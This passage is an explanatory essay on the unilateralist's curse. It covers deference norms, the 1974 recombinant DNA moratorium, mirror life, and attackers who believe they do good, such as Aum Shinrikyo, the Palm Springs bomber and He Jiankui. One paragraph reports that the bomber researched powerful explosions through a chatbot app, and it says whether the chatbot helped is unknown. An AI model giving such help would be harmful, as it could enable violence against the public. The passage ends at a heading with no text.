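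Malicious people could also correct their estimates, but this would mostly prevent them from doing good by mistake. Suppose that four of them can each post a method that would in fact do good, with a V* of +1, because vaccine developers would gain more from it than attackers. Each has a 15.9 per cent chance of mistaking it for harmful, so there is a 49.9 per cent chance that at least one of them posts it. If they corrected by posting only when their impression was below −1, that chance would fall to 8.8 per cent. For a harmful method, with a V* of −1, the chance that at least one of them posts it would fall only from over 99.9 to 94 per cent.

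Most real attackers, however, have their own aims and can misjudge whether an attack would further them. An extortionist may overestimate what victims will pay, and a terrorist group may underestimate how many supporters it will lose. For such attackers, it helps to separate an attack's effect on the common good from its value to the attacker, which could also be negative.

Suppose that five cells of one movement can each carry out an attack that would lose the movement more support than it gained, so that the attack's value to the movement is −1. This situation has the same mathematical structure as the unilateralist's curse. If each cell attacks whenever its first impression of the value is positive, there is a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one attacks. If each attacked only when its impression was at least +1, the chance would fall to 10.9 per cent.

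Correction can therefore prevent some attacks, and in this example it could save many lives. But which attacks it prevents depends on how useful they would be to the movement. For an attack worth +1 to the movement, there would still be a 97 per cent chance that one of the five cells went ahead. A leader who learns that a planned attack would backfire may also choose a different target or wait for a better moment. Changing the leader's mind about violence itself would take a different argument, unless the leader supports violence only because of a factual belief that can be corrected.

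The same arguments give Ben even less reason to stop. He has no supporters to lose and no ransom to collect, so any evidence that his plan would backfire must be evidence that it would kill fewer people.

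## Why deferring to others restrains only those willing to defer

Ana could correct her estimate properly and still conclude that posting her method would do good. Under a deference norm, she should nonetheless hold back if the right group or institution had decided against posting. The norm applies only to her actions, so she can still think that everyone else is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought".

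Deference norms are one way to follow the principle of conformity, which applies when several people could each carry out or block an act regardless of what the others want. Under the principle, each of them should act alone less often, enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. But it covers only people "acting out of concern for the common good". Ben has no such concern, so it doesn't apply to him.

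The condition also explains why anyone would accept the principle. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare their norms with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. Raz argues that people normally have reason to accept an authority if following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. Ana wants to save lives, and a group with better judgment than hers can help her do that. Deferring to the same group would only hinder Ben, who wants to kill people.

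### What each norm requires

Bostrom and colleagues suggest starting with a step they call collective deliberation, in which people share their evidence and reasoning. If this produces agreement, nobody has to defer, but people often still disagree after a full briefing. Discussion also depends on good faith, since a malicious participant could use it to learn which methods worry the experts most.

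When disagreement persists, the simplest norm is to let one person decide for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide. Everyone else must know who that person is and do nothing, however sure they are that they should act. This removes the bias toward action, but the group is then only as reliable as that one person, and few people would accept such a rule.

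A second norm is to defer to existing laws, customs and institutions where these would prevent the problem. People who know the rules can follow this norm without knowing one another. After two controversial papers in the early 2000s, one on a modified mousepox virus and the other on making poliovirus from scratch, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for dangerous information. The agreement had no legal force, and it could prevent publication only if every suitable journal took part.

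Institutions can also be biased or absent. Armstrong observes that the scientists who altered flu viruses relied partly on reviews by researchers whose priorities were close to their own. Where no international rule exists, deferring to national law moves the problem from individuals to countries, because the country most optimistic about an act is the most likely to permit it.

Everyone able to act could instead vote and follow the result. They would have to find one another, describe the act safely and comply if they lost. A majority vote follows the middle opinion, so one person's enormous error can't decide the outcome. This makes voting much better than private correction when errors are heavy-tailed. With the t distribution used earlier and V\* = −5, five people acting freely have a 3.8 per cent chance of a mistaken act, but a majority of them would wrongly approve it about once in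 220,000 cases.

It isn't obvious who should vote. If two of the three people able to act are in favour, but nearly all of the millions affected are against, a vote among the three seems unfair. The vote may also be skewed, because people who thought the act a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. But outsiders can't judge a secret method without learning it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest in the working paper that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret.

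Under the last norm, each person imagines a vote and acts only if they think a majority of those able to act would be in favour. This requires no communication, but it does require accurate predictions, and people who know only their own opinion tend to assume that others share it. Mistaken predictions can then bring back the curse. Suppose that most of a group would vote no, and each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly predicting a yes. In a group of five, the chance that at least one member makes that mistake and therefore acts is 41 per cent. In a group of twenty, it is 88 per cent.

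The table compares the norms for five sincere people with normally distributed errors and a σ of 1, assuming that everyone complies.

| Norm | Harmful act goes ahead (V\* = −1) | Good act missed (V\* = +1) | What people must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0.01% | Nothing about the others |
| One person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | Who decides |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | Who the others are |
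| Imagined vote, always predicted correctly | 3.1% | 3.1% | What the others think |

Deferring to an institution has no row because the result depends on the institution.

### The 1974 moratorium

Scientists have complied with a demanding norm of this kind at least once. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put this recombinant DNA into living *E. coli* next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), Berg was somewhat annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

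In 1973 other researchers described a much easier way to combine DNA from different organisms. Leading scientists became far more worried once less skilled people could do the work. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. The request covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

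Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", in the words of both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). Maxine Singer helped Berg organise the conference, so the second source is hardly neutral. No law required anyone to comply, and nobody enforced the request.

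Grace attributes this mainly to informal social pressure. The field was small, many of its most respected members had signed the letter, and commercial interest was still low. The committee also asked for little, partly so that others would agree. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach now that the field is larger and competition more intense.

Deference may have corrected a bias that the basic model leaves out. Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but accepted that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. In the model, errors average zero, but if the people able to act are generally biased toward approving their own projects, outside opinions are even more useful.

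The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported resuming the research under strict guidelines. Watson and two other eminent scientists voted against. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of the period, suggests the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some people were afraid to vote honestly. If so, the vote lost much of its value, since a group of voters who all copy one person's opinion is no more reliable than that person.

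The moratorium shows that scientists will sometimes defer to others even when this sets back their own work. It provides no evidence that deferring prevented a disaster, because the danger seems to have been close to zero. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had since done millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. According to Distillations magazine, Berg later said that the moratorium had been the right thing to do at the time but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

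The moratorium also did not test whether such a norm restrains malicious people. The scientists bound by it had careers and reputations in the field, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to start an epidemic. The organisers deliberately kept military uses of the technology off the Asilomar agenda.

Biologists are now attempting something similar with mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Immune systems might be unable to fight mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, crops and wildlife. No such organism exists, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could be created in ten to thirty years. In December 2024, researchers published a 299-page analysis in which they asked scientists to pause such work and funders not to support it (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025).

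*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the people behind that warning had worked toward mirror life before deciding against it, and that several American funders have confirmed they won't pay for it. No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, but restraint is easier while nobody has the ability. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports fears that progress in related fields could help "a bioterrorist, rogue state or even just a curious scientist" to succeed. The researchers' appeal might well persuade the curious scientist, who may also need a grant, but it gives the bioterrorist no reason to stop.

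### When some people don't comply

Suppose that four sincere people can each carry out an act worth −1, and there is a separate 10 per cent chance that somebody malicious will carry it out. If the sincere people follow their first impressions, the chance that someone acts is about 55 per cent. If each instead acts only on an impression of at least 1, that chance falls to about 18 per cent. This threshold was the best for four people in the earlier calculation, and it can stand in for any norm of similar strength.

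For worse acts, the norm makes much less difference.

| True value (V\*) | Risk without the norm | Risk if all four sincere people comply |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 55% | 18% |
| −2 | 18% | 10.5% |
| −3 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| −5 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At V\* = −5, the four sincere people together have only about a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, so nearly all the risk comes from malicious actors even without the norm. Heavy-tailed errors make little difference in a group this small. With the t distribution, the norm lowers the risk at −5 from 12.7 to 11.7 per cent. A larger sincere group with heavy-tailed errors would benefit more from the norm, since a disastrous mistake by one of its members would be more likely.

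Some sincere people will also refuse to defer. When V\* is −1, a single holdout among the four raises the overall risk from 18 to 29 per cent. Holdouts are unlikely to be typical, since they may be unusually confident in their own poor judgment or feel that their moral convictions forbid them to defer. If the holdout's errors are typically twice as large as other people's, the risk rises to about 42 per cent.

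As a norm spreads, the people who act alone are therefore increasingly those it doesn't influence. In the example with V\* = −1, treating the malicious risk as one possible attacker, about 14 per cent of lone acts are malicious when nobody follows the norm, 22 per cent when two of the four sincere people follow it, and 52 per cent when all four do. Attacks are no more common, but the expected number of lone acts of either kind falls from 0.73 to 0.19, mostly because there are fewer honest mistakes.

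This selection effect can make a successful norm look like a failure. Someone who studied only the lone acts that still occurred would find many attackers who had ignored the norm and might conclude that it was useless. The effect can also distort a vote among people able to do dangerous research. If cautious scientists leave the field, as some did with mirror life, most of the remaining voters would be people who were not persuaded by the warnings.

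### A voter who will not be bound

Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a geoengineering project affecting the whole world. Four agree to hold a vote and accept the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it, because it would influence what the others do without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage countries to accept the results of future votes.

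If the fifth country has already decided to go ahead, no vote can stop the project. Suppose instead that it goes ahead if its own estimate is positive, whatever the vote. When V\* is −1, the project then has about a 17 per cent chance of happening, compared with 3.1 per cent if all five accepted the vote.

If a tie counts as a no, excluding the fifth country from the vote doesn't change that figure. When that country favours the project, it will go ahead whether or not it has a vote. When it opposes the project, three of the other four must be in favour for a majority, whether or not its own vote counts. So the argument for exclusion depends on fairness and on the incentive. The incentive may work on a country that values its say in other decisions, but not on someone like Ben, who wants only the one outcome.

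A malicious voter can do damage while obeying the rules. If one of the five countries wanted the harm and always voted in favour, a majority would approve an act worth −1 about 12 per cent of the time. A group that settles a dangerous question by voting therefore needs some confidence in its members' motives as well as their judgment.

### Deference inside a harmful group

In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss walks out as soon as it suits him. The principle of conformity wouldn't ordinarily cover the bosses, since they aren't serving the common good. But they might think they are, and if they therefore followed the principle, they would help hold the cartel together.

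Suppose that keeping a cartel together is worth +1 to its five bosses, and that each boss estimates this value separately. If each left only when his estimate was below −1, rather than whenever it was negative, the chance of a collapse would fall from 57.8 to 10.9 per cent, the same fall as in the chance of an attack in the example of the violent movement with five cells. The stricter threshold makes the group better at serving its members' shared aim and leaves everyone else worse off.

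A deference norm can help hold a malicious group together, which is a more serious problem than attackers ignoring the norm. Caution prevented some of the cells' attacks because any one cell could launch one, but caution about leaving keeps the cartel going because it needs every member's cooperation. A conspiracy to make a biological weapon could have the same structure as the cartel if any member could end it by going to the police. A member with doubts who thought "the others know better" would be following the norm, and many lives might depend on that member breaking it.

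The effect of deferring depends on whom a person defers to. A doubting conspirator who imagined a vote among everyone the weapon might kill would get the right answer at once, but would keep quiet if the imagined voters were fellow conspirators.

### Whether conformity suppresses valuable dissent

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. Had Ellsberg imagined a vote among these people, he would probably have concluded that he should stay silent. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this seems the wrong result. They add that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters who faced opposition from their contemporaries. In the working paper, they call it "embarrassing" that their principle seems to imply that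 Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, builds on this admission. His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends and from punishments that range from lost funding to execution, and that improving on the usual way of doing things is hard anyway. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle, and he thinks that in most areas unilateral action does far more good than harm.

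The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that if people instinctively conform more than their own reasoning would justify, they may already be making about the right correction. Consciously following a principle of deference as well would then make them too cautious.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget the larger number who were wrong. They add that Ellsberg's imaginary electorate could include the American public, which might have voted for the leak. They also suggest that acting alone may have done good on balance in the past because it offset an excessive respect for authority. They suspect that this respect has weakened in science, which now rewards originality, so the curse may be more dangerous there than it used to be.

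The working paper also considers whether past dissenters were lucky. Irrational bets are unlikely to keep winning for centuries if they are independent, but these may not have been. If every defiant scientist was in effect betting that science would benefit humanity, they were all making the same bet, and it could have succeeded without being wise. If past dissenters were lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if they were offsetting a tendency to conform that still exists, removing the bias toward acting alone while leaving that tendency in place could make things worse.

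The reply about Ellsberg's electorate is useful but a little too convenient, since almost anyone can imagine a public that would agree with them. A better answer, from a commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that Ellsberg and Galileo faced opponents who didn't share their values. So did Tubman. Slaveholders weren't trying to serve the common good, so their opposition gave her no reason to doubt her own judgment of it. Semmelweis remains a problem for the principle, because his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live, as he did.

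### Irreversible mass harm

Hornbein allows that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. But he thinks people in those areas already understand the dangers, and altruists who act alone are "at most a minor factor". The calculation for V\* = −5 supports him where the harm is obvious, because nearly all the risk comes from attackers and a norm of deference would reduce it very little.

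But people don't always recognise a danger this large. Ireland reports that scientists first warned against mirror life in 1992, yet the EU, the United States and China all funded projects to create it, some as recently as 2019. Deferring to institutions wouldn't have prevented this, since they were paying for the work. A detailed analysis of how mirror bacteria could do harm seems to have changed minds. That fits Hornbein's advice to argue about specific harms rather than rely on a general suspicion of people who act alone.

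His historical argument is much weaker when one mistake could kill a large part of humanity. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 unilateral acts do good worth 1, while the other does harm worth 1,000. On average such acts do far more harm than good, yet a run of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of including no disaster, in which case a historian would see only benefits. If the harm were worth 50 instead, the same policy would do good overall. People can't tell from the past which of these worlds they live in, particularly since nobody would be left to study a record that included human extinction.

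One commenter on Hornbein's post thought acting alone would be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technology can do permanent damage on a global scale. Another answered that every age could have said the same. That is a fair warning against treating each invention as a special case, but the important question is whether anyone could undo the harm. People could still start washing their hands after Semmelweis's colleagues had been proved wrong, but nobody could recall a virus that had spread around the world.

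Mistaken caution is usually easier to reverse. When the fears about recombinant DNA proved unfounded, scientists had lost some time, but they could resume their experiments and relax the guidelines. This gives Ana a strong reason to defer before posting a method that could start a pandemic, because she can still post it next year. It doesn't justify deferring on every decision, since delay can also lead to deaths, for example by holding up a vaccine.

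In another of Hornbein's examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, though his instructions were to report an attack. Had he deferred to the system he worked for, he might have helped to start a nuclear war. The principle of conformity discourages people from blocking an act alone as much as from carrying one out alone. Treating the two equally seems wrong when the act could cause irreversible mass harm. A biologist should need other people's agreement to release something dangerous, but not to warn the authorities or refuse to help.

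## Mixed cases: people who attack in the belief that they are helping

Suppose a third biologist, Carl, posts the same virus method as Ana and Ben. Like Ben, he hopes somebody will use it, but like Ana, he believes he is doing good, because he thinks life contains so much suffering that the world would be better with nobody in it. He correctly estimates how many people the virus would kill. He is a sincere unilateralist because he is trying to serve the common good as he sees it, but he is also a malicious actor because he knowingly uses harm to do so.

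Carl is a mixed case, someone who intends what others regard as grave harm but believes it serves the good. Three questions reveal more about him than a choice between two labels:

- Would accurate facts change the decision?
- Would learning that nearly everyone disagrees change it?
- Does the person count as good what others count as harm?

The question about facts is what someone would do if they *believed* the truth. A man who attacks his neighbours because he thinks they are poisoning him would stop if he believed they were harmless, but he may reject all the evidence that they are. The question about disagreement is whether someone treats other people's judgment as a reason to doubt their own. The question about values separates Carl from Ana, who agrees with nearly everyone that mass death is terrible, and from Ben, who wants it but doesn't think it would be good for the world.

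| Why the person acts | Would accurate facts change the decision? | Would wide disagreement change it? | Does the person count others' harm as good? | What might reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error (Ana) | Yes | Often | No | Evidence, advice, correcting the estimate |
| Different values (Carl) | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Moral argument, if anything |
| Delusion | Yes, if the person could believe them | Rarely | Usually not | Treatment, or help from someone they trust |
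| Self-interest | Only facts about their own gains and losses | Only if it costs them something | No | Fines, liability, loss of reputation |
| Carelessness | Yes, if they stopped to think | Often | No | Checklists, training, a second reviewer |
| Wanting the harm (Ben) | Only facts about whether the plan will work | No | No, but he wants it anyway | Fear of punishment, perhaps |

Police or a locked laboratory could stop any of them, whatever their reasons. Real people also often belong in more than one row.

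### The mathematics without a shared V\*

The model of the unilateralist's curse gives each act a single true value, V\*, that everyone is trying to estimate. Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good consists of. It might depend on how evenly well-being is distributed, for example, or include things valuable in themselves. But they assume in a note that everyone shares "a single utility function", which means that everyone would rank outcomes the same way.

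If people have different values, each person needs a separate true value:

estimate of person i = V_i + d_i

Here V_i is the value that person i would give the act if they knew all the facts, and d_i is their error. V_i is positive for Carl but negative for nearly everyone else.

This means that better information won't deter someone whose own standards favour the attack. Suppose that a thousand people share a V\* of −3 and make normally distributed errors with a σ of 1. The chance that at least one of them acts is 74 per cent, and halving σ cuts it to about one in a million. If Carl replaces one of the thousand, and the act is worth +3 by his standards, the chance that somebody acts is over 99.9 per cent. Halving σ then raises that chance further, because Carl becomes less likely to hold back by mistake.

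Disagreements usually combine errors with differences in values. Suppose five people's estimates average −1 and have the same spread as in the earlier worked example, but half the variance comes from values and half from errors. The chance that at least one of them acts is still 57.8 per cent. Perfect information would lower that chance to about 34 per cent, compared with zero if they all shared the same values. Anyone who still acted would have made no factual mistake. Someone who saw only the five estimates couldn't tell whether the disagreement came partly from values or entirely from errors.

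Estimate correction also has no basis when the people holding back have different aims. Ana should worry when three other biologists hold back, because they want what she wants and may have noticed something she missed. Carl learns from their restraint only that they value human life, which he already knew. Similarly, a majority vote is a good way to find the right answer only among people who share aims. When aims differ, it may still be a fair way to decide, but the losers have no reason to think the winners are better informed.

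Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem in a note on self-interest. A self-interested person can make the wrong choice for the common good either because what benefits them is bad for everyone else or because they overestimate the benefit. Information helps only with the overestimate.

Suppose that selling a dangerous AI tool is worth −3 to the world but +1 to the seller. With a σ of 1, the seller goes ahead 84 per cent of the time, and halving σ raises that to 98 per cent. If the threat of lawsuits lowers the sale's value to the seller to −1, the chance is 16 per cent, and halving σ reduces it to 2 per cent. The threat of lawsuits can therefore make better information reduce the chance of a sale instead of increasing it. The same arithmetic applies to Carl, with his moral ideal in place of profit, but a court can't make him value human survival.

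### Aum Shinrikyo's doctrine of killing as salvation

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, taught its senior members that killing people could save them. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, this belief developed from *poa*, originally a ritual to guide a dead person's spirit to a better rebirth. In autumn 1988, a follower died during harsh ascetic training, and Aum's leaders hid the death. Shūji Taguchi, who had helped hide it, later lost faith and decided to tell the public. Aum's founder, Shōkō Asahara, had him killed. Asahara argued that killing Taguchi rescued him, because exposing Aum would have earned him such bad karma that he would have spent aeons in hell.

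A book extract on the website Apologetics Index calls this "a doctrine of altruistic murder", and at least one of the killers seems to have believed it. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he felt elated when he was chosen for the "salvation mission" of killing Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented Aum's critics. Aum members murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their infant son in November 1989.

It's hard to say what facts could have changed Nakagawa's mind, because nobody could show him what happens to a murdered man's spirit. Asahara's prophecies were easier to test. He predicted a final war for 1999, then 1997, then 1995, but police arrested him before any of those years ended.

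Public disagreement made Aum more dangerous. In February 1990 Asahara and his followers ran for parliament and all lost badly. Asahara blamed a conspiracy, though someone trying to find out whether they were right might have taken the result as a warning. That spring he gave up the idea that Aum could save everyone and taught that mass destruction was necessary to purify the world. His followers tried to release botulinum toxin in Tokyo to punish the voters, but the attack failed.

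The doctrine also served Aum's interests. Taguchi was about to expose the cult, and Sakamoto was investigating it. A 1994 sarin attack in Matsumoto targeted judges hearing a case against it. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, the subway attack was more likely meant to disrupt an expected police raid than to start a cosmic war. Senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour, partly by suggesting people to kill.

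All this is evidence of self-interest, but it doesn't prove that the beliefs were insincere. If Asahara believed that only Aum could save humanity, he would have seen protecting Aum as a way of serving humanity. Both motives would have led him to the same acts, so we can't tell from his record which mattered more. Nakagawa's elation is better evidence of sincere belief. One attack can therefore involve people from several rows of the table.

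### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises an affidavit that attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

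Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children because every new life adds suffering to the world. Efilists (from "life" spelled backwards) think it would be good if all conscious life ended. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, distinguishes efilism from pro-mortalism, which he describes as favouring an end to one's own existence while opposing harm to others. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, uses "promortalist" for people who think it is better for sentient beings to die soon, with or without their consent. Bartkus used "efilism" and "pro-mortalism" interchangeably. According to The Intercept (2025), the argument in his apparent manifesto was that dying earlier would prevent a person's future suffering and the suffering they would cause others.

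The FBI attributed "nihilistic ideations" to Bartkus. Baumgartner, drawing on the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, explains that efilism isn't nihilism, because a nihilist thinks that nothing is objectively right or wrong, whereas an efilist claims a moral duty to end suffering. That makes Bartkus much more like Carl than like Ben. It also means that someone arguing with him might have been able to appeal to his sense of moral duty.

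Such arguments exist among people who share some of Bartkus's beliefs, so a person could accept much of what he believed about suffering and still reject the bombing. The philosopher David Benatar, whose 2006 book made anti-natalism better known, considers being born a harm, but in an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database he called taking one's own life "another kind of harm". Pozzoli adds that not all efilists see themselves as violent, though several prominent ones have justified violence, played it down or called for it.

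Knowing the attack's likely results might also have affected Bartkus's decision. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the clinic was closed and that the blast damaged no embryos. Bartkus said he wanted to draw attention to efilism, and the attack did so. But a leading efilist, Gary Mosher, complained in a video the next day that the bomber had "put the entire subject in jeopardy", according to the Long Beach Post. If Bartkus had expected that reaction, he might have called off the attack or picked another target.

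Bartkus already knew that nearly everyone disagreed with him. Pozzoli describes a website on which Bartkus answered likely objections and insulted his opponents, and a half-hour recording in which he raised counterarguments only to reject them. He presented efilism as a truth that only a few people could see and accused social media companies of censoring it. Someone who thinks this way expects most people to disagree, so no amount of disagreement will seem to him like evidence that he is wrong.

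AI's part in the attack is less clear. Records from a chatbot application show that in January 2025 Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. Three days later Daniel Park, who shared his views, came to stay for two weeks. Prosecutors said that Park had supplied large amounts of a chemical used in explosives and that the two men ran experiments in a garage. The Justice Department's summary doesn't reveal what the chatbot answered or whether it helped. Bartkus also had a knowledgeable friend and had tested homemade explosives himself, so he might have built the bomb without AI. No trial will settle the question, because Park died in custody that June (Mallin and Sarnoff, 2025, *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*).

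### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

A person who doesn't want to hurt anybody can also do something that most people condemn. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had tried to disable a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter human cells. The children's fathers had HIV, and he said he wanted to protect the children from it.

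In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents and knowingly broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

Nearly everyone shares the goal of healthy children, so much of the dispute over He Jiankui's gene-edited babies was about facts. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that scientists had studied, and they could have caused unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. Other objections concerned values, such as whether anyone may make inheritable changes to people who cannot consent. Even so, the gap between He Jiankui's values and his critics' was far smaller than the gap between Bartkus's and almost everyone else's.

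He Jiankui resembles Ana in these respects. Many laboratories had the equipment to edit an embryo, most scientists thought it far too early to start a pregnancy with one, and one person went ahead. But scientists he consulted have said they warned him, and forging an ethical review suggests he expected a real one to go against him. Ana might never learn that her colleagues disagree with her, whereas He Jiankui seems to have known about the disagreement and worked around it. He later said he had moved too quickly, conceding a mistake about timing but not about the aim.

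The court's finding about fame and profit introduces self-interest as a motive, which can combine with honest error. Suppose an act is worth −1 to the world and people's estimates of its worth have a standard deviation (σ) of 1. A purely sincere person then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. If hope of fame makes the act look better by 1, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Halving σ would not lower that chance, because the attraction of fame exactly offsets the harm to the world. An ambitious scientist may therefore need a rule with penalties, even where good advice would be enough for a disinterested one.

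### Moral conviction and righteous violence

In 2009 Linda Skitka and her colleagues published a study of whether people defer less to authority when they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong. They questioned a nationally representative sample of 727 American adults before and after the Supreme Court ruled on assisted suicide in Oregon. People with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the court less to decide the case correctly, and their acceptance of the ruling depended more on whether they agreed with it. Stronger religious convictions, however, were associated with greater trust in the court.

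Skitka's group also tested whether people would resist a majority. Participants who opposed torture joined an online discussion in which the other members appeared to support it. Those who saw their opposition as a moral matter were less likely to give way, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly participants held the opinion.

These results suggest that a deference norm is weakest when people feel most certain they are right, but not that moral conviction is a warning sign of violence. Most people with strong moral views never hurt anybody, and the participants who resisted pressure to support torture were refusing to endorse harm. Accepting a court ruling is also much easier than giving up a plan someone has devoted their life to.

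Research on political conflict deals more directly with violence. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some participants considered what they would be giving up sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any material benefit. These people became angrier and more supportive of violence when a deal also offered money or other material benefits. Their opposition softened when the deal included a painful symbolic concession by the other side.

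A payment that would persuade a self-interested person may therefore provoke someone defending a sacred value. But the experiments measured opinions about violence, and only a tiny share of people who approve of an attack carry one out.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that much violence seems moral to the people who commit it. In five experiments that Rai published with other colleagues in 2017, participants who saw victims as less than human became more willing to hurt them for personal gain, but not for moral reasons. Someone who thinks a victim deserves to suffer needs to see that victim as a person, capable of guilt and pain. If that is right, reminding a righteous attacker that the victims are human may achieve very little. However, most participants were answering questions about imaginary situations, so the finding is only weak evidence about people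 like Nakagawa, who thought he was helping his victim.

### Who might want humanity destroyed

Phil Torres, a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has tried to classify the people who might destroy humanity if they could. Torres first separates error from terror, much like the distinction between Ana and Ben, and then divides the people with a motive into several kinds. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end so that a better one can begin. Misguided ethicists conclude through moral reasoning that humanity should be destroyed, for example because they think preventing suffering matters more than anything else. Radical environmentalists may want to remove humans for the sake of other species. Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons, such as rage at the world. One of Torres's examples is Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine High School killers, who wrote about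 his fantasies of wiping out humanity.

The classification is useful because these people would answer the three questions differently. An apocalyptic believer relies on supernatural claims. An environmentalist who wants humans gone may rely on a forecast about the planet, which evidence could in principle change. The moral reasoner may have all the facts right. Harris had no theory of the common good to correct. The categories do overlap, since Aum killed for an apocalypse that it also saw as a moral rescue.

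Torres's evidence consists mostly of what such people have written and done. It shows that each motive exists but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the people who held similar beliefs and never wrote them down, or who wrote them down and didn't mean them. Bartkus, whose attack came after Torres's classification, fits the "misguided ethicist" category fairly well, but he attacked one clinic and knew that he could not sterilise the planet.

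The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, asks what produces such people. He objects to treating the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization, as a fixed group. He hypothesises that totalitarianism radicalises "a significant fraction" of them. Some may embrace the regime's contempt for life, as in the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", and others may come to despise humanity after suffering under a regime.

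Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković also worries about a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to stop attackers and the surveillance radicalises more people. A programme that stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people making them would not reduce the number of successful attacks.

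Ćirković cites older scholarship on totalitarianism but offers no data on would-be destroyers, and he calls for further research. The novel he discusses contains a counterexample, which he acknowledges: Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire with radical ecological beliefs. Aum also developed in democratic Japan, and Bartkus lived in California. These cases don't refute Ćirković, because he claims only that totalitarianism accounts for part of the residual. Closed societies may also hide both their attackers and the evidence about them.

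His definition is a more serious problem. He counts ideologies as well as regimes as totalitarian, so Aum, whose members owed absolute obedience to one leader, could be an example of totalitarianism even though it operated in a democracy. If any ideology that leads people to mass murder counts as totalitarian, the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

A fair test would also need a comparison group. Suppose that 60 per cent of the residual had lived under totalitarian rule. If 60 per cent of everyone else had too, people with that experience would be no more likely than others to belong to the residual. If only 20 per cent of everyone else had, their odds of belonging to it would be six times as high as other people's. No one has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth.

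### When a chatbot supplies the false belief

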